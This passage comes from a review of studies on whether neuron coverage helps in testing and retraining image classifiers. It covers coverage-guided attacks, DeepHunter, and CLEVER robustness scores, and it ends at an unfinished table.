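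The experiment's design partly explains these low values. LeNet-5 was right on 98.68% of the MNIST test images, so a random suite of 1,000 contains about 13 failures, and nearly all such suites contain between 6 and 20. With so little difference between suites, random variation in coverage can easily hide a modest connection. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation but attribute the problem to the small number of natural failures. That can't be the only cause, because VGG-19 gets about 353 of every 1,000 ImageNet images wrong and its NC correlation was still only 0.18. Random ImageNet suites also differ little, and most have failure rates between 32% and 38%. The experiment therefore shows that coverage doesn't help in choosing between random samples of natural images, but it doesn't test natural suites whose failure rates differ widely. The main evidence on those is Li and colleagues'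 small comparison.

Chen and colleagues counted failures rather than faults, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether different wrong answers had the same cause. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) calls comparisons based on failure counts highly misleading. It instead groups similar misclassified inputs into clusters and counts each cluster as one fault.

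Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of natural inputs, *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, which tested 11 criteria on six image datasets and nine networks. Criteria that measure how neurons act together tracked the diversity of a test suite better than criteria that measure each neuron separately. The two most successful criteria, introduced by Xie and colleagues, trace paths of influential neurons through the network. The results depended heavily on each criterion's settings, especially how finely it divides activations.

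Wang and colleagues found that some of the older measures, LSA, DSA, SNAC and NBC, could help to pick out natural images that a classifier was likely to get wrong, as well as images unlike anything in its training data. SNAC and NBC picked out the unfamiliar images with less computation than the surprise scores, LSA and DSA. These results are compatible with the weak correlations that Chen and colleagues found, because the tasks were different. Wang and colleagues ranked individual images so that a tester could examine the most suspicious ones first, whereas Chen and colleagues compared the total coverage of whole suites. An unusually high activation can be a useful warning about one image. Coverage discards much of that information, because once one image has pushed a neuron above its training range, further images that do the same add nothing to the score.

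## What happens when test images are generated to raise coverage?

Random suites can show whether coverage helps to choose among existing images, but Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a guide for making new ones. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested that use by adding a term meant to raise neuron coverage when generating images with two standard attacks, C&W and PGD. They generated 2,095 test suites with the term at different strengths. For each suite, they measured how many images the classifier got wrong, how natural the images looked, and how evenly the classifier's answers were spread over the possible classes. Every suite had 100 images, so differences in size cannot explain the results.

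### The term added to the attacks

The extended version of C&W minimizes

$$\min_{\delta}\ \alpha \cdot L(x+\delta) + \|\delta\|_p + \lambda \sum_{l} \mathrm{div}\big(\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta),\, U\big)$$

The first two terms come from the original attack, with its weight now written as $\alpha$ and the size of the change measured as the largest change to any one pixel. In the new term, $\mathrm{out}_l(x+\delta)$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, and $U$ is a uniform distribution, in which every neuron in the layer is equally active. The function div measures how far the activations are from uniform, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the new term. PGD maximizes its objective instead of minimizing it, so the new term must be subtracted there.

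For div, the team used the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If a layer has $m$ neurons and $p_i$ is neuron $i$'s share of the layer's total activation, the divergence from uniform is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, U) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{1/m}$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution measures how unevenly activation is shared among neurons. For four neurons, it is 0 when their shares are equal and about 0.45 (using natural logarithms) when their shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Lowering the divergence shifts activation from the most active neurons toward the less active ones, some of which then cross the threshold and count as covered.

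The objective does not include neuron coverage (NC) itself. In the 2019 thesis version of the study, Harel-Canada and colleagues explain that computing NC took between 1 and 94 seconds, depending on the network, and an attack repeats its calculation thousands of times. NC is also a count that changes in jumps, so an attack has no gradient to follow.

The substitute usually raised NC. At a threshold of 0.2, NC rose by an average of 17% of its starting value, with increases ranging from about 4% for the network ResNet56 to 55% for a small digit classifier called FCNet10. But for one of the driving networks, NC at a threshold of 0.75 fell by an average of 16%. Unlike coverage, the substitute as written rewards each image separately for activating many neurons, even if other images in the suite already activate them. DeepXplore's search always targets a neuron that no earlier test has activated.

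### Eight networks and 64 correlations

Four of the networks classify MNIST digits and have between 478 and 35,410 neurons each. Another two, ResNet56 and DenseNet121, classify CIFAR-10 pictures and have more than 530,000 neurons each. The other two are versions of DAVE2, which predicts a steering angle from a picture of the road. To count wrong answers from the DAVE2 networks, the team divided the range of angles into 25 intervals of two degrees.

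Each suite began as 100 pictures, chosen at random with equal numbers from every class. The team then varied the weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 100,000, the layer the new term acted on, PGD's limit on the size of the change (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3), and a C&W setting for how confident the classifier's wrong answer should be. For each network and attack, they pooled the suites and correlated each outcome with NC at thresholds of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 correlations per outcome. Naturalness also has 64, because the team measured it in two ways on four networks. According to the thesis, the coefficients are Pearson's, which measure how closely two quantities follow a straight line.

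In the table, a correlation is favorable if higher coverage went with more wrong answers, more natural images or more evenly distributed answers. "Strong" means an absolute value of 0.7 or more.

| Outcome | Favorable | Of these, strong | Unfavorable | Of these, strong | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 23 | 2 | 33 | 1 | 8 |
| Naturalness | 20 | 1 | 44 | 10 | 0 |
| Output impartiality | 39 | 3 | 21 | 1 | 4 |

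Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether coverage has a strong, positive correlation with each outcome, and by that standard all three hypotheses clearly fail. The claim that coverage does harm needs separate evidence, and only the naturalness results provide much of it.

### Wrong answers

Of the 56 defined correlations between coverage and the share of wrong answers, 37 were weak and 16 moderate. Another eight were undefined, all for two networks attacked with C&W. A correlation is undefined when one of the two quantities never varies, so the attack probably had the same success rate on every suite for those networks.

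The results depended heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. For FCNet10 under C&W, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of 0 and 0.76 at 0.2, even though the images and the wrong answers were the same. At 0.75 the correlation was 0.04. Earlier researchers had used both 0 and 0.2, and a tester who relied on coverage would have reached opposite conclusions at those two thresholds.

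The one strongly negative correlation, −0.83 for DenseNet121 under C&W, comes from a threshold of 0, where the original images already activated 96.46% of the neurons. The added term never raised this coverage by more than 0.06% of its starting value. A correlation can be strong even when one quantity hardly changes, but a difference this small is of no practical use to a tester.

ResNet56 is the clearest exception to the negative findings. At thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, its correlations were between 0.52 and 0.59 under both attacks, so suites with higher coverage tended to contain more failures. FCNet5, another digit classifier, had correlations of −0.52 at both thresholds under PGD. The study provides no way to predict whether the correlation will be positive or negative for a given network.

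### Naturalness

A test image that no camera could produce is a poor test, even if the classifier gets it wrong. The team measured naturalness with two scores designed to judge generated images. Both use Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

The Inception Score (IS) is high when Inception assigns each image confidently to one class and the images as a group belong to many classes. If $p(y|x)$ is the set of class probabilities for image $x$ and $p(y)$ is their average over all the images, then

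$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Its lowest value is 1. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the altered images with the originals. It takes the activations of one of Inception's last layers, finds their mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for each set of images, and calculates

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

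A low FID means the two sets are similar, so a favorable correlation is negative for FID but positive for IS. The team left out MNIST because its digits on blank backgrounds are unlike the photographs Inception was trained on.

Suites with higher neuron coverage (NC) tended to contain less natural images, as two suites made for ResNet56 show. The first had an NC of 0.29, an Inception Score (IS) of 1.97 and a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 0.10. The second had an NC of 0.33, an IS of 1.48 and an FID of 2.96. A lower IS and a higher FID both indicate less natural images. Both suites were visibly distorted, but the second was much worse. Across all suites, the correlation between NC and FID was as high as 0.97, for DAVE2 under PGD.

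This is the most convincing of the three results, with ten strong unfavorable correlations and one favorable one, but there are exceptions. Harel-Canada and colleagues write that raising NC "invariably" increases FID, but 8 of the 32 FID correlations were negative, the strongest at −0.31. DenseNet121 under C&W had positive IS correlations at every threshold, including the one result that supported the hypothesis (0.73). More than half of the PGD results were not statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues attribute this to PGD's fixed limit on how much an image can change, which leaves little variation in naturalness for coverage to correlate with.

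The scores are meant for sets of thousands of images, so estimates from 100 are rougher. IS is also an awkward measure for driving pictures, because they all show roads and so are unlikely to score well for variety, however realistic they are.

### Output impartiality

The third measure addresses a different worry. If a suite causes a hundred wrong answers and they are all "cat", it has probably exercised only a small part of the classifier's behavior. Harel-Canada and colleagues call the opposite quality output impartiality and measure it with Pielou's evenness, which ecologists use to describe how evenly a population is divided among species. If $p_k$ is the share of images that the classifier assigns to class $k$, and there are $|C|$ classes, then

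$$\text{evenness} = \frac{-\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k}{\log |C|}$$

It is 1 when every class receives the same number of answers and 0 when one class receives them all.

The abstract reports that higher coverage leads to "more biased prediction preferences", but 39 of the 60 defined correlations are positive, meaning that higher coverage went with less biased predictions. The thesis, which covers the six image classifiers but not the driving networks, calls this the most favorable finding for NC, but notes that over half of its positive correlations were weak and not significant.

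Even the strong positive results are doubtful, because of how the team built the suites. Each one starts with equal numbers from every class. If an attack fails on every picture, the classifier's answers stay almost perfectly even, so a useless attack scores very well on impartiality. All three strong positive correlations come from cases where higher coverage went with fewer wrong answers:

| Network, attack and threshold | Correlation of NC with wrong answers | Correlation of NC with impartiality |
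|---|---|---|
| FCNet10, C&W, 0 | −0.67 | 0.77 |
| DenseNet121, C&W, 0 | −0.83 | 0.79 |
| FCNet5, PGD, 0.2 | −0.52 | 0.74 |

The pattern was reversed for FCNet10 under C&W at a threshold of 0.2, where higher coverage correlated with more wrong answers (0.76) and less impartiality (−0.70). In these cases the impartiality score may simply reflect how often the attack failed. Calculating evenness over the wrong answers alone would have avoided the problem.

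### Why the digit 8 took over

In a separate experiment on MNIST, the team examined which classes gain when an attack raises coverage. They took 100 test images of each digit and measured the NC of each group at ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9. At each threshold they ranked the digits from highest coverage (1) to lowest (10), then averaged the ranks. On average, the digits 8 (2.1), 5 (2.9) and 2 (3.1) ranked highest, and 9 (7.4), 1 (8.2) and 6 (8.6) ranked lowest.

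Next they took 300 images, 30 of each digit, that the network Conv2DNet had classified correctly, and altered them with the extended attack. NC at a threshold of 0.2 rose by about 40%, to 0.34. The network classified 45% of the altered images, or 135, as 8. Only 30 of the original images were 8s, so it classified at least 105 images of other digits as 8. The digits 6, 1 and 9 were among those it predicted least often.

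Harel-Canada and colleagues explain that pictures of an 8 activate more neurons, so making other digits resemble an 8 is an easy way to raise coverage. The ranking supports this explanation, since it does predict the winner. But the original suite already contained thirty 8s that covered those neurons, so turning a 3 into another 8 should add little to the suite's coverage. The added term, which substitutes for coverage, still rewards the change because it scores each image on its own activity. The 8s may therefore dominate more because of this substitute than because of coverage itself, and a search that tracked which neurons earlier images had activated might not favor 8s so heavily.

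The example also overstates the typical effect. Across all of Conv2DNet's suites, the correlation between NC at 0.2 and impartiality was −0.02 under C&W and 0.11 under PGD, so higher coverage did not generally skew this network's answers. The published evenness score for the altered suite, 0.26, must be a mistake, since a suite with 45% of its answers in one of ten classes cannot score below about 0.30. Harel-Canada and colleagues give 0.74 in the thesis, and the published figure appears to be 1 minus that. An evenness of 0.74 means the answers were noticeably skewed but still spread across several classes.

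### Images from DeepXplore and DeepTest

To check whether another way of raising coverage might have produced better tests, Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the public code of DeepXplore and DeepTest on the MNIST and driving datasets. Both systems use neuron coverage to guide test generation. DeepTest, from 2018, transforms road pictures and looks for changes in the steering angle that should not occur.

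None of the correlations for DeepXplore was strong enough to support any of the three hypotheses. DeepTest had one strong positive correlation, between impartiality and NC at a threshold of 0.5. Many of the images were also useless as tests. Both systems turned detailed road scenes completely white but kept the original steering angle as the correct answer, which no person or program could infer from a blank picture. The team's own images had an average FID that was better than DeepXplore's by a factor of 458 and better than DeepTest's by a factor of 3,887.

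This check makes it less likely that the weak correlations are specific to the new term. It is weaker evidence on whether coverage caused the white images, because DeepXplore can brighten a whole picture and might produce them even without a coverage goal.

### Does coverage do the harm, or does the extra goal?

The more weight the team gave to the added term, the less often the attacks succeeded:

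| Weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

The drop in success may not mean that pursuing coverage suppresses failures, because an attack with two goals will usually do worse at the first than an attack with only that goal. Adding a term that rewarded greener images would probably have lowered success too, and that would not show that green images are bad at revealing faults. The experiment did not compare the coverage term with an irrelevant term of similar strength, so it cannot separate the effect of coverage from the effect of adding any second goal.

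The same problem affects the correlations, because each one pools suites made with every value of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ tends to increase coverage and reduce success, which by itself lowers the correlation between them. It can also make images less natural under C&W, since the attack then gives relatively less weight to keeping the change small. Raising PGD's limit from 0.1 to 0.3 allows more distortion and more change in the activations, so coverage and FID could rise together without either affecting the other. Comparing suites that share the same settings would remove much of this confounding.

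The results suggest that the competing goal matters more than coverage. Average attack success fell at every step as $\lambda$ grew, but coverage itself had no consistent relationship with success. At thresholds above 0, their average correlation across networks was between −0.08 and 0.09 for both attacks. If higher coverage made the attacks fail, it should correlate with failure at least as strongly as $\lambda$ does.

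Harel-Canada and colleagues describe their result inconsistently. They write in the abstract that higher coverage "leads to fewer defects detected", but in the introduction that "our result is about a lack of correlation, not causation". They also note that the new term does not necessarily harm an attack, since about 23% of the suites had a success rate of 100%. Their data support only the more cautious claim in the introduction.

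Later researchers have repeated both descriptions of the result. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* reports that taking coverage into account reduced the number of test inputs found. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, say that the added term reduces PGD's ability to generate adversarial examples. Their description is closer to what the experiment changed.

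The distinction may not matter much to someone building a test generator. If adding a coverage goal means finding fewer failures, it is not worth adding unless it brings some other benefit, whatever the mechanism. DeepXplore's own MNIST runs had already shown such a drop. The distinction matters for the broader question of whether coverage is a misleading measure, because a fair test of that should not force a trade-off between raising coverage and finding failures.

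### Generating tests without a competing attack

A partial repeat of the experiment does not settle the matter. Epping (2024), *Ist Neuron-Coverage ein sinnvolles Maß für das Testen tiefer neuronaler Netze?*, applied the extended PGD attack to ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent classifier with about 28.6 million parameters, using a very small part of ImageNet. Epping saw signs of all three original results but suspected that these results depend on the test data. The attack also contained the same added term, so it has the same problem of competing goals.

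*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) avoided that problem in two ways. First, it measured how much new coverage ordinary attacks add when they are not designed to raise it. For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the standard test images raised NC at a threshold of 0.75 by 2.15 percentage points over the training images. Adversarial versions of the training images raised it by only 1.43 points with PGD and 0.90 with C&W, although at least 98% of them fooled the network. PGD images made from the test images raised NC by even less, 0.41 points, so the small gains were not simply a result of altering images already in the training set. The two other networks showed the same pattern. Images that almost always cause failures therefore added less coverage than images that the network mostly classifies correctly, and no competing term can explain the difference.

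Their second experiment used coverage to guide a search without an attack. Starting from 1,000 test images, the search applied random changes such as rotation, blurring and brightness shifts. It kept a changed image only if it raised the chosen coverage measure and stayed within a limit on the amount of change. Yuan and colleagues' own new measure led to the most errors, ahead of random changes and all the older criteria, especially KMNC, NBC and SNAC. They suggest that random changes can rarely activate an inactive neuron without help from gradients, so the older criteria would give the search little guidance. The comparison with random changes is imperfect, though, because the random search accepted every change, however large.

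In the newest study, *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used coverage to choose which changes to apply when generating text inputs to test transformer language models, the type behind current chatbots. Guidance by measures that count single neurons produced slightly more adversarial examples (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction). So coverage guidance does not always reduce the number of failures, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such a small gain justifies the computation needed to measure coverage on such large models.

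## Does retraining on high-coverage tests make a classifier more robust?

Testing for coverage could be worthwhile even if it finds fewer failures, as long as those failures are more useful for improving the classifier. In the cycle that researchers copied from bug fixing, developers generate images that raise coverage and cause mistakes, retrain the network on them with the correct labels, and test the new network the same way.

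Retraining on adversarial examples (adversarial training) can improve robustness even if no one measures coverage. The question is therefore whether higher coverage makes the added images more useful.

### Early claims about retraining

Pei and colleagues trained three LeNet classifiers on 60,000 MNIST digits, added 100 images generated by DeepXplore, and trained for five more passes through the data. DeepXplore labeled the new images automatically, using the majority answer of several networks. Accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than it did with the same number of adversarial or randomly selected images.

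This result is weak evidence about coverage, because the DeepXplore images differed from the others in several ways. They had visible changes, such as different lighting, and networks disagreed on them. A fairer test would have compared them with images that DeepXplore generated with its coverage term switched off. The experiment also measured accuracy, which can rise without any gain in robustness.

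The inventors of surprise coverage similarly claimed that retraining helps more when the added images span a wider range of surprise, according to *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019). Yan and colleagues quote the inventors' figure for the gain in accuracy on adversarial examples as up to 77.5%. *Exploring ML testing in practice* (2022), a review carried out with the company Axis Communications, turned the idea into a rule for developers. But Axis itself chose a different method after comparing surprise with other ways of choosing images.

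### One hundred classifiers and the CLEVER score

Dong and colleagues started with 25 classifiers, 14 for MNIST and 11 for CIFAR-10, from the LeNet, VGG, ResNet and GoogLeNet families. They attacked each one with FGSM, JSMA and C&W, then retrained it separately on the images from each attack, which produced 75 more classifiers. They calculated 25 metrics, covering coverage, robustness, and the behavior of the attacks and the retrained networks, and used Kendall's tau to look for correlations between them. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

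One of their two measures of robustness was the CLEVER score, from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). It estimates how much an image can change, in any direction, before the classifier's answer could change. Let $g(x)$ be the classifier's output for its predicted class minus its output for some other class. The classifier won't switch to that other class as long as $g$ is above zero. If $g$ is 2 for the original image and can fall by at most 10 per unit of change, no change smaller than 0.2 can cause the switch.

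The difficulty is finding the steepest possible fall. CLEVER picks random points within a distance $R$ of the image $x_0$, in batches, and records the largest gradient in each batch. It then fits a statistical distribution for extreme values to these maxima and uses it to estimate the overall maximum, $\hat{L}$. The score is

$$\mathrm{CLEVER}(x_0) = \min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{\hat{L}},\ R\right)$$

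and a higher score means a more robust classifier. The other measure, the global Lipschitz constant, uses only the network's weights. It limits how much each layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, and for simple networks it is the product of these limits over all the layers.

Neuron coverage (NC) had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER score, between −0.16 and −0.29, and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. On CIFAR-10, KMNC, TKNC and likelihood-based surprise also correlated negatively with CLEVER. Among the coverage measures, only SNAC on CIFAR-10 correlated positively with robustness, and the correlation was weak.

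Because all the classifiers for a dataset ran the same standard test images, these correlations reflect differences between networks, not between test suites. If wide networks contained many neurons that rarely activate and also happened to be more robust, coverage and robustness would be negatively correlated for reasons unrelated to the quality of the tests. Dong and colleagues found that some of their other correlations changed sign between network families, and GoogLeNet was often the exception.

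### Did robustness rise with coverage?

Dong and colleagues also ran a second analysis that more closely matches the retraining cycle. For each retrained classifier, they calculated how much the adversarial images had raised the test set's coverage and how much retraining had changed the classifier's robustness. They found no significant correlation between the two changes for any criterion except TKNC, where larger coverage gains on CIFAR-10 correlated with smaller gains in the CLEVER score.

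Dong and colleagues did not try to improve coverage in this experiment, although they write in their abstract that "improving coverage does not help improve the robustness". All the images they added came from gradient-based attacks, and any rise in coverage was a side effect. The sets probably differed in size, since the team kept only the successful images, and average success rates ranged from 25% for JSMA on the MNIST VGG networks to 94% for FGSM on LeNet. A larger set would tend to raise coverage more and might improve robustness more. These size differences should have made a positive correlation easier to find, so its absence counts somewhat against coverage.

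The robustness scores may, however, be too noisy to reveal a modest relationship. A single CLEVER score for the largest GoogLeNet took 12 hours of GPU time, so the team used only 50 images for that family. The scores can also be systematically too high. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out that CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee one. In gradient masking, a network's gradients near an image give little or no sign of nearby adversarial examples, and these small gradients make the CLEVER score too high. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, adapted the score to networks that mask gradients by transforming the input in a non-differentiable way, but masking can have other causes. If retraining masked the gradients of some of Dong and colleagues' classifiers, those classifiers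 would appear to have gained robustness that they did not have.

Some of the other metrics correlated with the gains in robustness. On CIFAR-10, the CLEVER score rose more when the retrained classifier kept more of the original's performance on ordinary images, and two of these correlations were moderate.

### Training sets with increasing coverage

Yan and colleagues deliberately raised coverage for eight classifiers: three LeNets for MNIST, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, and three smaller networks for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers from Google Street View. For each classifier, they generated a large pool of adversarial examples and added to the training set the 250 that would raise its coverage the most. They repeated this ten times, adding 2,500 images in total, and retrained the classifier on each of the ten enlarged sets.

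The team measured each classifier's robustness with 11 metrics, including how often attacks succeeded, how confident the classifier was in its wrong answers, and how large the changes to the images had to be. None of the metrics improved steadily as coverage rose, although each new classifier should have been more robust than the last if retraining worked like bug fixing. The correlations between the coverage measures and these metrics all lay between −0.4 and 0.4.

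Steady improvement is a demanding standard, because retraining is random enough that an occasional dip would be normal even if coverage helped. Coverage also had little room to grow on some criteria, since the original MNIST training set already activated every neuron of LeNet-1 at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3. Finally, 2,500 images is only about 4% of the MNIST training set, so the effect on robustness may have been small whichever images the team chose.

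The correlations also pool all the networks and datasets, so differences between networks could hide a relationship between coverage and robustness within each one. In a similar analysis of how the coverage measures relate to one another, the correlation between NC at a threshold of 0.3 and NC at 0.9 was −0.35. For a single network, adding images can't raise one of these and lower the other, so the negative value probably reflects differences between networks.

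The experiment has no comparison group either. Each set had more coverage and more images than the one before, so a rise in robustness would not have shown that coverage was the cause. The team could have settled this by also retraining on 250 randomly chosen adversarial examples at each step.

### DeepHunter compared with PGD

Yan and colleagues also compared coverage-guided generation with a gradient-based attack. They used DeepHunter (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) for the coverage-guided generation. DeepHunter is adapted from fuzzing, a way of testing software by making random changes to its inputs.

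DeepHunter picks a batch of images, changes some of them at random, and runs them through the classifier. If the classifier gets a changed image wrong, DeepHunter saves that image as a failed test. The remaining images form a new batch, which DeepHunter keeps for further changes if it raises coverage. Coverage therefore guides which images DeepHunter goes on changing, but DeepHunter can report failures that don't raise coverage.

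DeepHunter changes images in eight ways. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four move pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). To keep the images recognizable, it moves the pixels of any one image at most once. It can change a few pixels by any amount, but if it changes many, it limits the change to each.

Yan and colleagues used each method to generate 1,000 images for each classifier. The table shows the share of images that the classifier got wrong and the average size of the largest pixel change in an image.

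| Classifier | Wrong answers, DeepHunter | Wrong answers, PGD | Largest change, DeepHunter | Largest change, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (MNIST) | 92.5% | 100% | 0.986 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 90.0% | 100% | 0.983 | 0.3 |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 84.3% | 100% | 0.963 | 0.3 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 88.7% | 3.114 | 0.031 |
| ResNet-20 (CIFAR-10) | 94.4% | 99.8% | 3.242 | 0.031 |
| SADL-1 (SVHN) | 61.7% | 100% | 0.689 | 0.031 |
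| SADL-2 (SVHN) | 92.4% | 99.9% | 0.714 | 0.031 |
| SADL-3 (SVHN) | 64.4% | 100% | 0.675 | 0.031 |

PGD caused more failures on every classifier except VGG-16, using much smaller changes. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in size is partly due to how they measure change. If DeepHunter shifts a white digit slightly on its black background, some pixels change from black to white, the largest possible change, yet the digit looks the same. DeepHunter's own limit allows this because it compares the image with a version already shifted or rotated. The CIFAR-10 figures above 3 also cannot be on a scale from 0 to 1, so the hundredfold gap there may partly reflect how the team scaled the images.

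The comparison shows that PGD finds failures faster than DeepHunter, but it doesn't show how much coverage contributes to DeepHunter's results. The two methods also differ in the changes they make and in their use of gradients, and Yan and colleagues did not run DeepHunter without coverage guidance.

They also tested coverage more directly by modifying their gradient-based attacks to fool the classifier while limiting how much the images changed coverage. The attacks still succeeded almost every time, on all the classifiers and datasets. They found many new failures with little new coverage, so a classifier can still have many undiscovered failures after tests with high coverage.

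### Each kind of retraining helps against its own images

Yan and colleagues then retrained two versions of each of the eight classifiers, one on a mixture of ordinary and coverage-guided images and the other using adversarial training with PGD. The table shows how each version performed on new images of both kinds. "Change" is the difference from the original classifier's accuracy, in percentage points.

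| Classifier | Coverage-guided retraining: change on coverage-guided images | Coverage-guided retraining: accuracy under PGD | PGD training: change on coverage-guided images | PGD training: accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | +2.4 | 0% | +3.4 | 19.2% |
| LeNet-4 | +2.3 | 0% | +1.1 | 9.6% |
| LeNet-5 | +1.1 | 0% | +0.2 | 30.5% |
| VGG-16 | −47.4 | 10.0% | −1.4 | 40.9% |
| ResNet-20 | +1.4 | 0.1% | −1.7 | 36.6% |
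| SADL-1 | +6.9 | 0% | −4.8 | 46.6% |
| SADL-2 | +5.9 | 0.1% | −4.8 | 44.6% |
| SADL-3 | +5.1 | 1.1% | −5.2 | 50.6% |

Retraining on coverage-guided images gave almost no protection against PGD. The apparent exception, VGG-16, failed to converge in training and was right about 10% of the time on every kind of image, which is chance level for ten classes. PGD training helped considerably against PGD, but on coverage-guided images it raised accuracy only for the MNIST classifiers and lowered it for the other five.

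The one advantage of coverage-guided retraining was that it raised accuracy on ordinary images for five of the eight classifiers, by 1.7 to 4.3 points on SVHN, while PGD training lowered it for all eight.

The comparison under PGD was not entirely fair to coverage-guided retraining. PGD training keeps generating adversarial images aimed at the network's current weaknesses, while coverage-guided retraining adds a fixed set of images once. The two methods also train the classifier on different kinds of change, so a classifier trained on rotated and blurred pictures may fail under PGD because its training included no changes like PGD's. To separate the effect of coverage from that of the kind of change, the team would have needed a third version, retrained on images with DeepHunter's changes but no coverage guidance.

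Coverage-guided retraining has improved robustness to gradient-based attacks in some conditions. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared ADAPT, a coverage-guided generator, with their own search, which is guided by how close an image's loss is to the highest loss nearby. They gave both methods the same amount of time on four datasets, retrained the classifiers on the generated images, and measured accuracy on adversarial images from FGSM and PGD. Robustness rose by an average of 24.79% with ADAPT and 39.67% with the loss-guided search, even though ADAPT had produced more images.

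Half of the adversarial images in the *RobOT* evaluation came from FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD, which may help explain why its coverage-guided retraining looks so much better than Yan and colleagues'. The evaluation also suits a loss-based search, since FGSM and PGD both try to raise the loss. Still, coverage-guided images can clearly be useful for retraining, though it is unclear whether coverage makes them useful.

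### Failures that raise coverage and failures that don't

Yang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of coverage. They repeated Yan and colleagues' experiments and added a larger network, ResNet-56, and a set of satellite images called EuroSAT. Yan and colleagues had measured coverage on the original classifier throughout. Yang and colleagues instead generated new images after each round of retraining and measured their coverage on the latest classifier, which is more realistic because developers would test each new version.

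They used DeepHunter's random changes to produce images that the classifier misclassified, then divided them into those that raised coverage and those that did not. They retrained one series of classifiers on the first group and another on the second. Both groups contained only misclassified images from the same generator, so they should have differed mainly in coverage.

The images that raised coverage were no better for retraining. Yang and colleagues compared the two series on the 11 metrics that Yan and colleagues had used, testing whether values in one series tended to be higher than in the other. The p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so none of the differences was statistically significant. The p-value was 0.245 for the share of adversarial images that the classifiers got wrong.

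This is better evidence against coverage than the earlier correlations, but it does not rule out a modest benefit. A p-value of 0.079 is close to the usual cutoff, and Yang and colleagues do not report how large the differences were. Their published procedure also keeps every qualifying image and does not equalize the group sizes. Coverage tends to level off after the first few images, so the group of images that did not raise it may well have been larger, which would have given the classifiers retrained on it more examples to learn from.

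Another detail of the procedure weakens the contrast between the groups. As written, the procedure checks whether each image adds coverage beyond that of the original training set, without counting the images already selected. A hundred images that activate the same new neuron would therefore all count as raising coverage. A developer trying to maximize coverage would keep one of them and look for images that activate other neurons.

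### Do coverage-guided images reveal different weaknesses?

Yang and colleagues confirmed that FGSM and PGD cause more failures than DeepHunter, and that adversarial training with FGSM and PGD lowers accuracy on DeepHunter's images. They also found that retraining generally lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and say that Yan and colleagues' tables show the same. But those tables are more mixed for coverage-guided retraining, which improved accuracy on ordinary images for five of the eight classifiers.

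Yan and colleagues had suggested that gradient-based training does not help with DeepHunter's images because PGD adjusts pixel values, while DeepHunter can also rotate or shift the whole picture. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation with two restricted versions of DeepHunter, one limited to pixel-value changes such as contrast, brightness and noise, and one limited to moving, stretching, rotating or blurring the picture. Gradient-based training did not help more against the first version than against the second.

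They conclude that coverage-guided and gradient-based methods reveal different defects even when they use the same kinds of change. If so, coverage might be worth pursuing even though it finds fewer failures. Similarly, in *RobOT*, classifiers retrained on images from attacks did noticeably worse on tests from three coverage-guided generators than on further images from the attacks.

But neither experiment shows that coverage caused the difference. A classifier could easily learn to handle a brighter picture but not thousands of tiny pixel changes chosen by gradient, or the reverse. Random brightness changes without coverage guidance might reveal the same weaknesses that DeepHunter does.

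### Retraining a person detector with and without coverage

*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* includes a comparison that the other experiments lack, between failures found with a coverage requirement and failures found without one. Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner used YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, to find people in photographs of crowds. They changed the photographs and looked for cases where the detector's score fell to 60% of its original value or less, or in some runs to 30% or less. In most runs, a changed photograph counted as a failure only if it also had higher coverage than the original. In the others, the drop in score was enough.

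They made natural changes to the images, such as adjusting brightness, contrast and sharpness, flipping and cropping, and adversarial changes, using an attack designed for object detectors. For each kind of change, they retrained eight detectors on failures that met a coverage condition (based on NC, NBC, SNAC, or NBC and SNAC combined) and two on failures found without a coverage condition. The table shows the average improvement as a percentage of the detector's score before retraining.

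| Test photographs | Natural changes, with coverage condition | Natural changes, without | Adversarial changes, with coverage condition | Adversarial changes, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
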